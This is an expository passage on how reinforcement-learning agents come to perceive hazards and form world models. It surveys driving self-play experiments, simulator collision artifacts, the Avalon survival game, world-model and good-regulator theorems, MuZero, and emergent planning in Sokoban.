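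Beckmann and colleagues probed the networks and found that the extra task had mainly improved the networks' record of the streets. The probes identified the next intersection for 94.8 percent of legal moves, compared with 81.9 percent for the same design without the extra task. On long trips, the network also got its position wrong at 0.24 percent of steps instead of 0.56 percent. But success in their harsher detour test rose only from 77.5 to 78.5 percent.

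It makes sense that practice at predicting the next state would teach a network the streets, because the next state depends on where a street leads. But both networks learned from random walks, which already teach most of the map. The same practice might teach less to a courier that keeps to its quickest routes, because it would still have no experience of the streets it never enters.

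## Learning to notice hazards

An internal map includes the streets but not a cyclist who may ride out of one. To avoid the cyclist, a courier needs *hazard perception*, the ability to recognize a danger early enough to act on it. The agent is rewarded for deliveries and not directly for avoiding danger, so it can learn this ability only if accidents reduce the number of deliveries it completes.

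### From a crash to an early warning

Suppose the van crashes just past junction C on the earlier street with four junctions and loses 200 points. The discount factor is still 0.9 and the step size 0.5. Ignoring deliveries, the estimate at C falls by 100. The van doesn't crash on the next trip, but when it reaches C, the estimate at B falls by 45 because it is updated from the estimate at C. One trip later, the estimate at A falls by about 20. The drop in value now begins at A, two junctions before C, where the van still has time to brake.

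So far the agent has only learned that this street is bad. The cause may be a tall hedge that hides a side road. The network can learn to detect the hedge because doing so makes its estimates more accurate, which is also why it learned to tell similar corners apart. If the estimate also depends on the van's speed, the agent can learn that arriving fast at a hidden side road is worth less than arriving slowly. Training then makes braking more likely when a hedge comes into view, although nobody rewarded the agent for noticing hedges.

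### What a crash has to cost

Learning to notice hazards is worthwhile only if an agent would lose more points on average from crashes than from slowing down. Suppose a delivery earns 1 point, and driving fast through a blind junction causes a crash once in 5,000 passages. Slowing down prevents the crash but loses 0.01 points through delay. If the agent loses 200 points in a crash, driving fast loses an average of 200 / 5,000 = 0.04 points per passage, so slowing down is better. If it loses only the parcel, the average loss is 1 / 5,000 = 0.0002 points. Driving fast is then optimal, and the agent has no reason to learn which junctions are blind.

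The two choices are equal when a crash loses the agent 50 points. An agent that earns points only for deliveries can lose that many only by missing later deliveries. If it earns one point per delivery and makes a delivery every ten minutes, the crash has to keep its van off the road for more than eight hours.

Discounting can leave the agent with too little reason to slow down, even if a crash would destroy the van for good. With a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, all its future deliveries are worth about 9.5 points now, which is too little to justify slowing down. With a factor of 0.999, they are worth about 99 points, which is enough. A designer who chose the discount factor to make training easier could therefore have unintentionally determined whether the agent learns caution.

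### Dangers the agent has never met

Even with a penalty of 200 points, the agent may never find out that the junction is dangerous. After 1,000 fast passages, the chance that it has not yet crashed is $(1 - 1/5000)^{1000}$, or about 82 percent. It needs about 15,000 passages for a 95 percent chance of at least one crash.

One crash may not have a lasting effect either. Suppose the agent keeps a separate estimate for driving fast through the junction, with a step size of 0.1. A crash lowers this estimate by 20 points, far more than the correct 0.04. Each safe fast passage then removes a tenth of the remaining drop. After 73 of them, the drop is smaller than the loss from slowing down, and the agent goes back to speeding, usually long before the next crash, which is on average 5,000 passages away. An agent that slows down after the crash may stay cautious for some time because it makes few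 fast passages, but occasional experiments with driving fast will eventually end its caution.

Recognizing the same danger in different places makes learning much easier. If the van passes each of a city's 100 junctions with hedges 1,000 times, it can expect about 20 crashes in total. A network that treats the junctions as one kind of place can learn from all 20 crashes, while one that memorizes each junction separately will have no crash to learn from at most junctions.

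### When contact costs nothing

A simulator's design can accidentally remove the penalty for collisions. In Habitat, a simulator for indoor robots, a virtual robot that hit a wall slid along it instead of stopping. Many simulators and video games work this way because it makes control smoother for people. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) found that agents trained by reinforcement learning exploited this by pushing into obstacles and sliding around them. Habitat measured each step as a straight line from start to end, so some of their paths seemed to pass through walls and were shorter than the shortest possible route.

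A real robot's bump sensors make it stop on contact, whereas a simulated agent may slide along the obstacle. Kadian and colleagues put cardboard obstacles in a room of 6.5 by 10 meters and scanned it to make a virtual copy. They then sent nine trained agents on the same trips in the room and the copy, 810 runs in total. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the real robot varied widely, and the correlation between the two rates was 0.18. When the researchers turned sliding off in the test simulator, the correlation rose to 0.844. They picked the best of 22 combinations of settings using the same nine agents, so 0.844 is probably a little too high.

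Kadian and colleagues' results are milder than their claim that policies which rely on sliding fail "disastrously" in the real world. The three agents that had trained with sliding averaged a path efficiency of 61 percent on the real robot, compared with 55 percent for the six that had trained without it. Those six had also trained with random errors in their movements, which may have affected their scores. The harm from relying on sliding is clearer in simulated homes full of furniture, where turning sliding off lowered efficiency by an average of 27 percentage points for the agents that had trained with it and 17 for the others.

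Habitat still enables sliding by default, according to *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025). Most researchers now disable it, but the paper found it enabled in the code for at least one published navigation method.

An agent can learn to notice contact without learning to avoid it. The blind agents described earlier learned to detect collisions because this helped them locate walls. A van that could brush against cyclists without losing time might also learn to detect the contact, but the delivery reward would give it no reason to keep its distance.

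### Two large driving experiments

Traffic is a harder test because the dangers move. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple used a simulator called Gigaflow to train a network through *self-play*, in which an agent learns by interacting with copies of itself. One network controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 on a map, each with its own destination. It drove 1.6 billion kilometers in training, equal to 9,500 years of driving, without any data from human drivers. If it had passed one blind junction per kilometer at the crash rate above, it would have crashed at those junctions 320,000 times.

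*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) trained one driver among other traffic in each of two simulators. The driver in CARLA, which simulates imaginary towns, trained for 300 million steps, or about 8,300 hours of driving. The driver in nuPlan, which uses recordings of real traffic, trained for 500 million steps, or about 13,900 hours.

Both groups describe their rewards as simple or minimal. These are the terms, with CaRL's as used in CARLA:

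| | Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | Jaeger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 1 point for each waypoint and for the destination | Percentage of the route completed, 100 points in all |
| Collision | Lose 0 to 3 points, plus 0.1 for each meter per second of speed | Episode ends, lose 1 point |
| Leaving the road | Lose 0 to 3 points | Episode ends |
| Red light or stop sign | Lose 0 to 1 point | Episode ends, lose 1 point for a red light |
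| Near miss | No term | Progress reward halved for the next 500 steps |
| Speeding | No term | Progress reward falls to zero at 8 km/h over the limit |
| Lane position | Small terms for direction and centering | Progress reward falls to zero at the lane marking, and is zero on the sidewalk or in oncoming lanes |
| Harsh acceleration or turning | Lose up to 0.1 points for each type of limit exceeded | Progress reward reduced by up to half for the next 500 steps |
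| Other | Small reward for moving, small penalties for reversing and for time spent moving | Episode ends after a wrong turn of more than 30 meters or 90 seconds without moving |

Gigaflow gives each driver its own values, drawn at random from the ranges in the middle column. The network therefore learns many driving styles, and the researchers can later ask for a cautious one. The lane terms have weights of 0.00025 to 0.025 per second for direction and 0.00025 to 0.0075 for centering. The reward for moving is 0.0025 per second, the penalty for reversing is 0.00025 to 0.0075, and the time penalty is 0.000025.

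These rewards are simple in that they don't specify how to avoid a crash, such as when to brake or which vehicle to watch. But they are much more complicated than a point per delivery. Both directly penalize collisions, leaving the road and running red lights, so an agent that stops at a red light has learned something its designers rewarded. CaRL also has a near-miss term, which penalizes the agent at each step if the simulator predicts a collision within the next second, assuming everyone keeps their speed. Only anticipation beyond that second is clearly an instrumental competence in CaRL. Gigaflow has no near-miss term, so it is the better evidence that agents can learn warning signs from penalties for crashes.

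A much simpler reward has worked on empty roads. In *Goal-constrained Sparse Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Driving*, Agarwal, de Beaucorps and de Charette (2021) gave their agents 1 point for reaching the goal and no other reward or penalty, even for crashing. The agents received a map-like view from above and used separate policies for going straight, turning left and turning right. Training began with goals 1 meter away and ended with goals 100 meters away. The cars learned to stay on the road and slow down before turns, presumably because a car that missed the turn did not reach the goal in time. They also cut corners, since nothing in the reward discouraged it. On streets they had not trained on, they reached 82 percent of goals at 100 meters and 41 percent at 300 meters. Because there was no other traffic, the experiment tested only whether agents learn the danger of taking a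 bend too fast.

### Positions instead of images

Neither of the two large experiments used camera images. Gigaflow gave each driver the position, direction, size and speed of up to 20 nearby road users within 200 meters. CaRL received a map-like picture, seen from above, that showed every nearby vehicle and pedestrian, with a line in front of each vehicle showing where it would go at its current speed. These experiments therefore test whether an agent can judge danger, not whether it can perceive it. A courier with a camera would first have to recognize, for example, that a shape behind a parked truck is a child.

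Gigaflow also did not simulate objects blocking the view, so a hedge did not make a junction more dangerous. Even if it had, drivers might not have learned caution there from Gigaflow's reward. The discount factor is 0.999 per step of 0.3 seconds, so a delay of one second reduces the value of 3 expected points by about 0.01 points. In a collision at 10 meters per second, a driver loses at most 4 points directly, or 7 if it also loses the 3 points it expected to earn. Slowing down for one second would then be worthwhile only if it prevented a crash at least once in about 700 passages. The low crash rates in this experiment probably depend on drivers seeing most dangers coming and avoiding them with very little loss of reward.

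### What the drivers learned

The value function in Gigaflow learned to recognize dangerous situations before a crash. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues placed a simulated car at every position on a stretch of road and recorded the network's estimates. The estimate was low when the car was taking a sharp corner too fast, and when it stood still in front of an approaching vehicle. They also removed other road users one at a time to see how each affected the estimate. A speeding car approaching a line of vehicles at a red light lowered it even when the agent could do nothing about the car. When they put an obstacle 156 meters ahead, the agent chose another route. This is good evidence that an agent can learn from crashes to recognize the danger that precedes them, although the simulator supplied the information about other vehicles directly.

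Jaeger and colleagues found a case where the reward gave agents too little reason to avoid crashes. Each nuPlan scene lasts 15 seconds, and an agent that finished its route early had no more reward to earn, so it lost nothing by crashing. Agents drove aggressively to make quick progress and took less care to avoid collisions. The researchers fixed this by giving 60 of the 100 available points for surviving to the end of the scene. A courier near the end of its shift could have the same problem if its reward stops when the shift ends.

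Discounting also weakens the penalty of ending the episode. A CaRL agent that crashes halfway along its route misses the remaining 50 points for progress, but its discount factor is 0.99 per tenth of a second, so reward a minute away counts for almost nothing. On a one-kilometer training route, at the agent's average test speed of 16.4 km/h, the crash reduces its discounted reward by roughly 5 or 6 points.

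### How often they crashed

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one network on three sets of driving tests without further training, and it beat the best earlier results on all three. In nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. The researchers attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to simulated pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other drivers running red lights. In Waymax, another such simulator, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and they judged that it could have avoided five. The researchers were judging their own system, but its total collision rate in Waymax was also low, at 0.43 percent of scenes, compared with 4.59 percent for a network trained to imitate human drivers.

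On a set of CARLA routes called Longest6, it collided with vehicles less often than the best hand-written driver, at a rate of 0.08 compared with 0.20. But it hit pedestrians at a rate of 0.02, while the hand-written driver hit none.

When the researchers set the network to drive cautiously, it averaged more than 3 million kilometers between incidents. For reference, they mention that American drivers average about 829,000 kilometers per police-reported crash. The two figures are not really comparable, because the network was driving among 50 equally cautious copies of itself, in a version of its training simulator without the random movement errors it had trained with.

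CaRL's results in CARLA come from 36 routes, each with 5 to 21 staged dangers, such as another car running a red light. Its driving score, which combines progress with penalties for infractions, was 64 out of 100. Roach, an earlier agent trained by reinforcement learning, scored 22. CaRL's collision rates were 0.36 with vehicles and 0.01 with pedestrians, compared with 2.42 and 0.45 for Roach. PDM-Lite, a hand-written driver, did better than both, with a score of 73 and collision rates of 0.18 and 0, but it received advance information about which danger was coming.

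In nuPlan, CaRL scored 90.6 when the other cars reacted to it, compared with 93.8 for the Gigaflow network. A version of CaRL with a reward adjusted to match nuPlan's scoring reached 93.1 after a billion steps, while Gigaflow trained for a trillion. Neither group tested its driver in a real car.

### What made the difference

Jaeger and colleagues tested whether their simpler reward was responsible for the improvement. Roach's reward adds up separate terms for speed, position and direction, partly based on what a hand-written driver would do. With updates that each averaged over 256 driving steps, Roach's reward produced a driving score of 34 and CaRL's produced 21. With 1,024 steps per update, CaRL's reward produced 38 and Roach's produced 2. With Roach's reward and the larger updates, the agents got stuck standing still on many routes, because this scored well on position and direction.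 Some agents also learned early in training to wait at green lights, because they earned reward for standing still when the light next turned red.

Longer training helped even more. Training for 300 million steps instead of 10 million, with larger updates, raised CaRL's score from 31 to 64. A simple reward can therefore teach an agent to avoid danger, but it may seem to fail in a small experiment.

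How far an agent can see also affects which dangers it can learn to avoid. Roach's picture extended only 30 meters ahead, which is too short at higher speeds because stopping takes much longer. Jaeger and colleagues extended it to 78 meters and stopped showing the planned lane between junctions. The rate of collisions with vehicles fell from 1.41 to 0.91, but the overall score also fell, from 41 to 31, because the agent took more wrong turns. Since they made both changes together, it isn't clear how much of the safety improvement came from seeing farther. The final agent recovered much of the lost progress through longer training, but it still missed highway exits, and cars that ran red lights still hit it from behind.

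### Staying alive in Avalon

Agents in *Avalon* learn about danger from images. Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues (2022) built this survival game, which has 20 tasks set in landscapes that a program generates. The agent receives a small color image with depth information, and data about its own body. Its reward is the change in its energy. It gains energy by eating and loses it when a predator attacks or it falls too far, and the episode ends when it has none left. The reward is the same in every task, and only the landscape differs. In the "avoid" task, for example, a predator threatens the agent on its way to food.

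An attack lowers the reward immediately, so Avalon does not show that an agent can learn about danger purely from the goal of living longer. But the reward has no separate term for noticing a predator or keeping away from a cliff, so these abilities are useful only as a means to more reward.

The scores below are for a learning algorithm called IMPALA, on a scale where an agent that acts at random scores 0 and the average human player scores 1.

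| Task | After 50 million steps | After 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a predator | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Fight a predator | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Climb down safely | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Survive with many dangers combined | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The agents learned something about individual dangers but could barely cope with several at once. Ten times as much training helped little. The algorithms date from 2022, so these scores don't show the most that current agents could learn. Albrecht and colleagues also warn that a score above zero can come from an unexpected trick. For example, an agent could do fairly well at "avoid" by running quickly to the food, without paying much attention to the predator.

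Agents trained without a curriculum that made the landscapes harder as they improved did no better than chance on any task. Agents trained only on "avoid" failed to learn it, while agents trained on many tasks learned part of it. An agent that can't yet find food gains nothing by escaping a predator. Similarly, a courier may have to become fairly good at deliveries before it loses enough reward in a crash to learn anything from it.

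### Making rare dangers easier to learn

As a driver improves, it has fewer crashes to learn from, and most of its experience becomes uneventful. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues addressed this with *advantage filtering*. An action's advantage is how much better or worse it turns out than the value function predicted. In each round of training, they discarded every step whose advantage, positive or negative, was smaller than about 1 percent of the largest. This removed about 80 percent of the steps and made training 2.3 times as fast.

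Filtering also produced a better driver. In a test with about 30 percent of the full computing budget, the network without filtering stopped improving at a much lower score on one set of CARLA routes. It also failed to reach up to 5 percent of its destinations in time. One possible reason is that filtering keeps the agent from forgetting rare lessons. In the earlier example, a crash lowered the estimate for driving fast by 20 points, and safe passages gradually erased the drop. If the largest recent surprise was 200 points, the filter would discard safe passages once the remaining drop was below 2 points. The agent would then stay cautious, though more so than the true risk justifies. But filtering can't help an agent that has never crashed, because it only selects from experience the agent already has.

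A designer can also make dangers more common. Jaeger and colleagues tried to place a staged danger about every 100 meters along their training routes. They note that Roach originally trained without such dangers and did badly when other researchers tested it on routes that had them. In Gigaflow, up to 5 percent of drivers sometimes could not see other vehicles, and up to 10 percent braked sharply for no reason. The others could not tell which drivers these were, so they had to learn to leave room for mistakes. Other researchers train a second agent to create situations that are dangerous but still possible to escape.

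Staging dangers can make an agent too cautious. If the designer makes crashes at blind junctions 100 times as common, or one in 50 passages, the agent will crash an average of 20 times in 1,000 passages. But it will also overestimate the risk by a factor of 100, and slow down whenever the penalty for a crash is more than half a point, rather than more than 50 points. If the designer knows the true rate, they can correct for this by giving each staged crash about a hundredth of the normal weight in training.

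Variety in the surroundings helps too. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports how often self-play drivers caused collisions among rule-following traffic after training on different numbers of maps. The rate fell from 42.8 percent with 10 maps to 28.9 percent with 100, 5.8 percent with 1,000 and 3.2 percent with 10,000. It was 3.8 percent with 50,000 maps, so the benefit had leveled off.

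Self-play drivers meet only the dangers that copies of themselves create, and people may drive differently. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that drivers trained purely to maximize reward can behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with humans. A little human data can help, and it also reduced collisions when maps were scarce. In the 2026 experiment, adding 30 minutes of recorded human driving to training on 100 maps lowered the collision rate from 28.9 to 16.8 percent, while adding three hours lowered it only to 21.8 percent. Training on 1,000 maps without human data did better than either.

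## When reaching goals requires a world model

A driver that brakes near a tall hedge may predict that a cyclist could ride out from behind it. Or it may have learned only that braking there leads to more reward, which is a useful habit but not a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that reaches a wide enough range of goals can't rely on such habits alone and must have learned how its environment responds to its actions.

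Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lists meanings that range from video generators to action policies, which can contain a model implicitly. Richens and colleagues define it strictly as an estimate of the probability of each possible next state after each action, with limited error.

### The theorem

The theorem's environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. For a courier, a state might be the van's position together with whether the drawbridge is up. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$, or $P$ for short. These probabilities never change, the agent always observes the current state, and it can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal rather than a reward, and the goal and everything that has happened so far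 fully determine each action it takes.

A basic goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either immediately, at the next step or at any time in the future. Goals can have several steps in a fixed order, such as reaching the bridge, crossing it and then reaching the hospital. The number of steps is the goal's *depth*, $n$. A goal can also contain alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed by either repairing a machine or finding an engineer.

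The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its *failure rate* $\delta$ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent, so it is a form of *regret*. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80 percent of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 72 percent of the time. Suppose the failure rate is at most $\delta$ on every goal of up to $n$ steps, where $n$ is greater than 1. Richens and colleagues prove that one can then calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each probability from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

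$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $\delta = 0$ and $n = 51$, the bound for an event that happens half the time is $\sqrt{0.5/50}$, or 0.10. The bound shrinks as goals get longer, so longer goals can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, but if it maintains that rate on goals of 501 steps, the bound is again 0.10.

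When $P$ is 0 or 1, the bound is 0. So if taking any given street always leads to the same junction, the choices of an agent that meets the theorem's conditions would reveal the whole street plan.

### How choices reveal a probability

In the proof, researchers offer the agent a series of bets. Suppose a street crosses a railroad, and a train stops the van on 30 percent of its trips. Researchers give the agent a goal with two alternatives, both of which require it to drive up to the crossing 25 times. It achieves the first if a train stops it at most seven times, and the second if a train stops it more often. Its first action, such as turning left or right out of the depot, has to show which alternative it is pursuing. Each trip uses two steps of the goal, one for driving up to the crossing and one for the outcome, so the goal has 51 steps including the first action.

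There is no time limit, so after the first action the agent only has to keep returning to the crossing, by any route. Its chance of success then depends on whether it chose the likelier alternative.

In this example, the probability of at most seven stops is about 51 percent, and the probability of at most six is about 34 percent. A perfect agent will therefore bet on "more than" when the number in the bet is six or lower, and on "at most" when it is seven or higher. Researchers who see it switch at seven can work out that the probability of a train is between about 26 and 30 percent, without watching the van drive or looking inside its network.

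An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 may get a close bet wrong. At seven, where the chances are 51 and 49 percent, it could choose either side. At six or eight, one side is about twice as likely as the other, so the agent must choose the likelier one. The point where it switches sides therefore gives a less exact estimate.

One-step goals don't require a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it must reach with its next action and still reveal nothing useful about the probabilities. To reach a neighboring junction in one move, it only needs a list of which turn is most likely to lead to each junction. It doesn't need to know whether that turn works 60 or 99 percent of the time.

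The researchers tried their method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that learned from records of random actions. Agents with more training could handle longer goals, and their choices yielded more accurate estimates. The average error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, like the bound in the theorem. The error fell this way even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. A low average failure rate therefore seems to be enough in practice, but these environments were tiny compared with a city.

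### Dangers that are too rare

For an event with a probability of 1 percent, the bound with $\delta = 0$ and $n = 51$ is about 0.02, twice the probability. An estimate of zero would therefore satisfy the theorem, and an agent may treat a 1 percent danger as impossible.

A danger with a 1 percent chance of occurring on each trip has a 78 percent chance of never occurring in 25 trips. A perfect agent therefore bets that it won't occur, just as it would if the danger did not exist. It makes the same choices in all of these bets for any chance below about 2.7 percent per trip.

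For a danger with a 1 percent probability, the bound becomes smaller than that probability only when $n$ reaches about 200. At the blind junction in the previous section, one fast passage in 5,000 ended in a crash, so $n$ would have to be about 10,000. The theorem also assumes that the agent can always return to any earlier state, so it doesn't cover a crash that destroys the van. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect that a capable courier will know about the worst dangers.

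### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The first is that the agent never acts at random. The extended theorem allows random choices if the failure rate is below one half. An agent with a higher failure rate could decide every bet by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is weaker for random agents. With 25 trips, no failures and a probability of one half, the bound is 0.18 instead of 0.10. For agents that don't act at random, Cifuentes also proves that simpler bets are enough, such as a choice between meeting a train on several trips in a row and meeting none on several trips in a row.

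The second assumption is that the agent can observe its state. The result still holds without this assumption, even in a city where every corner looks the same, because the bets only require the agent to know which outcome is more likely. After its first choice, the agent can drive at random, since random driving will eventually bring it back to the crossing as often as necessary.

The goals also refer to the true state of the world, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent might not need a model. For example, in a city where everything looks the same, the best policy would not depend on where the streets lead.

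### Which orders would require a model

Ordinary deliveries are not much like these bets. An order to take a parcel to one address is a goal with a single step, for which the theorem guarantees nothing. A list of 50 addresses has more steps, but there is no time limit, so a van that knows none of the streets and turns at random at every corner will eventually reach each address in order, giving it a failure rate of zero on such lists.

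An order book resembles the required set of goals if it includes choices between jobs that can fail permanently. Suppose the agent can accept one of two contracts to carry 25 hot meals across a drawbridge. One pays only if the bridge delays at most five of the meals, and the other pays only if it delays more than five. The agent's choice shows which outcome it treats as more likely. To do well on such contracts for every threshold and every street, it would need accurate estimates of how often each delay occurs. The required set also includes orders with exact instructions, such as to turn left at the station and be on Mill Street at the next step. A fixed daily round includes neither such orders nor choices between contracts.

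Most real deliveries have deadlines, which would make random driving useless. But the theorem's goals include no penalty for taking longer, and Cifuentes warns that adding one might make the extended result false. The earlier calculations and experiments are therefore better reasons than the theorem to expect a courier with ordinary orders to learn a map. Richens and colleagues think other sets of tasks would also require a world model, but they leave finding them to future work.

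The theorem shows that an agent's policy contains the information in a world model but, as the researchers point out, not that the agent plans with it. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem without predicting anything. Trained networks can also contain accurate information without planning with it. The taxi-route network with an accurate record of the streets chose its way mainly by compass direction.

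### Knowing part of the city

An imperfect agent can't meet the theorem's conditions for goals of every length, at least if it chooses its actions based only on the goal and the current state. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that such an agent will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently long goal. This can happen when small weaknesses compound. If the agent gets past a junction 99 percent as reliably as the best agent, it will get past it 500 times in a row less than 1 percent as often as the best agent does.

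Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using bets like those about the railroad crossing. An agent that does well on these bets must have an accurate estimate for the crossing, whatever it knows about other streets. With 25 repetitions, a failure rate of 0.1 and a probability of one half, the estimate is off by at most about 0.055. Testing single transitions is more realistic for a courier whose orders come from one district, because it might know the two bridges most of its deliveries depend on and have a poor model of everything else.

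The test compares the agent's choices with the true probability, so it is only practical when someone already knows that probability. A city can use it to confirm that the agent knows how often a particular bridge opens, but not to find out how often the bridge opens if nobody has counted.

### When the city itself changes

A delivery agent may face changes to the city as well as new orders. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a *causal* model, which represents what causes what. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to such changes requires more knowledge than reaching new goals in an unchanged environment.

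Suppose a raised drawbridge and a line of waiting cars always appear together. To plan deliveries in the city as it is, the agent only has to know that they go together and how long the delay lasts. It doesn't need to know whether the bridge causes the line or the line causes the bridge to rise. Then roadwork begins near the bridge and also causes lines of cars. An agent that knows the raised bridge caused the earlier lines can infer that a line no longer means the bridge is up, while one that knows only the old correlation may take a long detour around a bridge that is down.

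### The good regulator theorem

The much older *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves a much weaker result than its title claims. Writers often cite it as proof of the title's claim, that any successful controller must contain a model of what it controls.

Conant and Ashby's *regulator* responds to events in some system, and the event and the response together determine an outcome. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* uses the usual example of a thermostat that responds to changes in the temperature outside. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if its outcomes vary as little as possible, which they measure by entropy. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes, it could make its outcomes less varied by favoring one of the responses. The simplest optimal regulator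 therefore always responds to the same event in the same way. Conant and Ashby call this fixed rule from events to responses a model of the system. They acknowledge that other regulators can be just as good without being models, but call these "unnecessarily complex".

Richens and colleagues object that the rule could prescribe the same response to every event. For example, a courier that never leaves the depot delivers nothing every day, so its outcomes don't vary and it counts as an optimal regulator. Its rule, to stay parked whatever the traffic, contains no information about the city.

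*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a replacement for the original theorem. It counts an agent as a good regulator if the agent can keep itself and its environment within a set of acceptable states indefinitely. An observer can then always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment, which the agent updates consistently as new information arrives. This applies to many simple systems that seem to have no model. But the interpretation comes partly from the observer, and the beliefs may be trivial. The result of Richens and colleagues applies to far fewer agents but guarantees that their information about the environment is accurate.

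### Predicting only what affects reward

The principle of *value equivalence* points in the opposite direction from the world-model theorem. It holds that an agent needs to predict only what affects its reward. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model with limited capacity should not waste it on other details. They compare models by the values that one step of planning produces:

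$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,r + \gamma v(s')\,]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy that chooses the action, and $v$ assigns a value to each possible next state. Two models are value equivalent if they give the same result for every $\pi$ and $v$ that the agent will use.

Suppose a left turn leads to junction C 70 percent of the time and to junction D otherwise, because police sometimes divert traffic. For one customer, both junctions are worth 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the left turn is worth 0.72. A model that always predicts C is wrong on 30 percent of trips but also gives 0.72, so for this customer it is as good as the true model. For a second customer, C is worth 0.8 and D only 0.2. The left turn is now worth about 0.56, but the model still gives 0.72. An agent that serves both customers needs to know about the diversion.

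Grimm and colleagues prove that fewer models qualify as a model has to give correct values for more policies and value functions, until only the true model is left. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a model has 1,900 probabilities that can vary independently. If it must give correct values for all five actions, ten independent value functions leave at most 1,000 of these probabilities free, and twenty leave none. Each customer's door has its own value function, so a courier with many customers would need a much more complete model than a courier with one.

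Both theories therefore imply that a wider range of goals calls for a more accurate model, though Grimm and colleagues consider only agents that plan with a model. An agent could instead store the values themselves and not use a model. However many customers there are, the theories still differ on what the agent must predict. The goals in the theorem can refer to any state, including one in which a shop has a red awning, so the agent would have to predict the color of awnings too. But no delivery depends on that color, so a courier could ignore it without losing any reward.

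### What MuZero's model learned

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is the best-known agent with a model of this kind. Unlike its predecessor AlphaZero, which was given the rules of the game, MuZero searches using a model it learns. It trains this model to predict rewards, values and its own choices of move, but not the next board or screen. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), reducing the errors in these predictions also brings the model closer to value equivalence, at least for the policy that collected the data.

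He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how good such models are in practice. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft, and 20 to play the video game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each model predicted for a series of actions with the rewards the actions earned.

The predictions were almost perfect one or two steps ahead, but the errors grew over the next several steps. The errors were also larger for sequences of actions that the agent would rarely take. In the first two tasks, a model from early in training was bad at evaluating the better policies that the same agent developed later. An agent with such a model may fail to recognize an improvement even when its search finds one.

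MuZero normally avoids this problem because its policy guides the search toward moves it would probably make anyway. When He and colleagues removed that guidance and let the agents search freely, planning still worked to some extent for the pole but failed completely in the other two tasks. Free search worked much better for the pole when it used the true rules instead of the learned model. The guidance therefore not only saves time but also keeps the search where the model is accurate.

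A courier with a model like this might plan well along its usual routes and badly after a road closure, when it needs a plan most. The networks trained on efficient taxi routes had the same weakness. But each of these MuZero agents had only one goal. According to both theories, an agent that serves many addresses should need a better model, and this experiment doesn't test whether such an agent would learn one.

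### Planning without a built-in planner

MuZero's designers gave it a search procedure. The best evidence that an agent can learn to plan without being given one comes from the puzzle Sokoban. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid and can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* examines an agent that learned the box-pushing game Sokoban over 250 million moves, without being given a model of the rules or a planner. The researchers say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses the results to guide its actions. They used probes to read the agent's plan from its memory. For each square, the plan indicated whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction.

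The researchers could also watch the plan develop. It grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often in several places at once. In some puzzles, the agent first planned a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting, its plans improved. During training, the agent began to benefit from waiting at about the time its plans became readable.

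The plans also controlled what the agent did. In the intervention described earlier, the agent solved the puzzle by the longer walking route in 90 to 99 percent of attempts, depending on which layer of the network the researchers changed. Random patterns of similar strength had this effect in 28 to 34 percent of attempts. Longer routes for a box were harder to impose, with success in 56 to 81 percent of attempts, compared with 4 to 32 percent for random patterns.

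In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a similar network and found plans that predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a puzzle, which gave it more time to compute before it touched a box. Training had favored this behavior, though nobody had programmed it.

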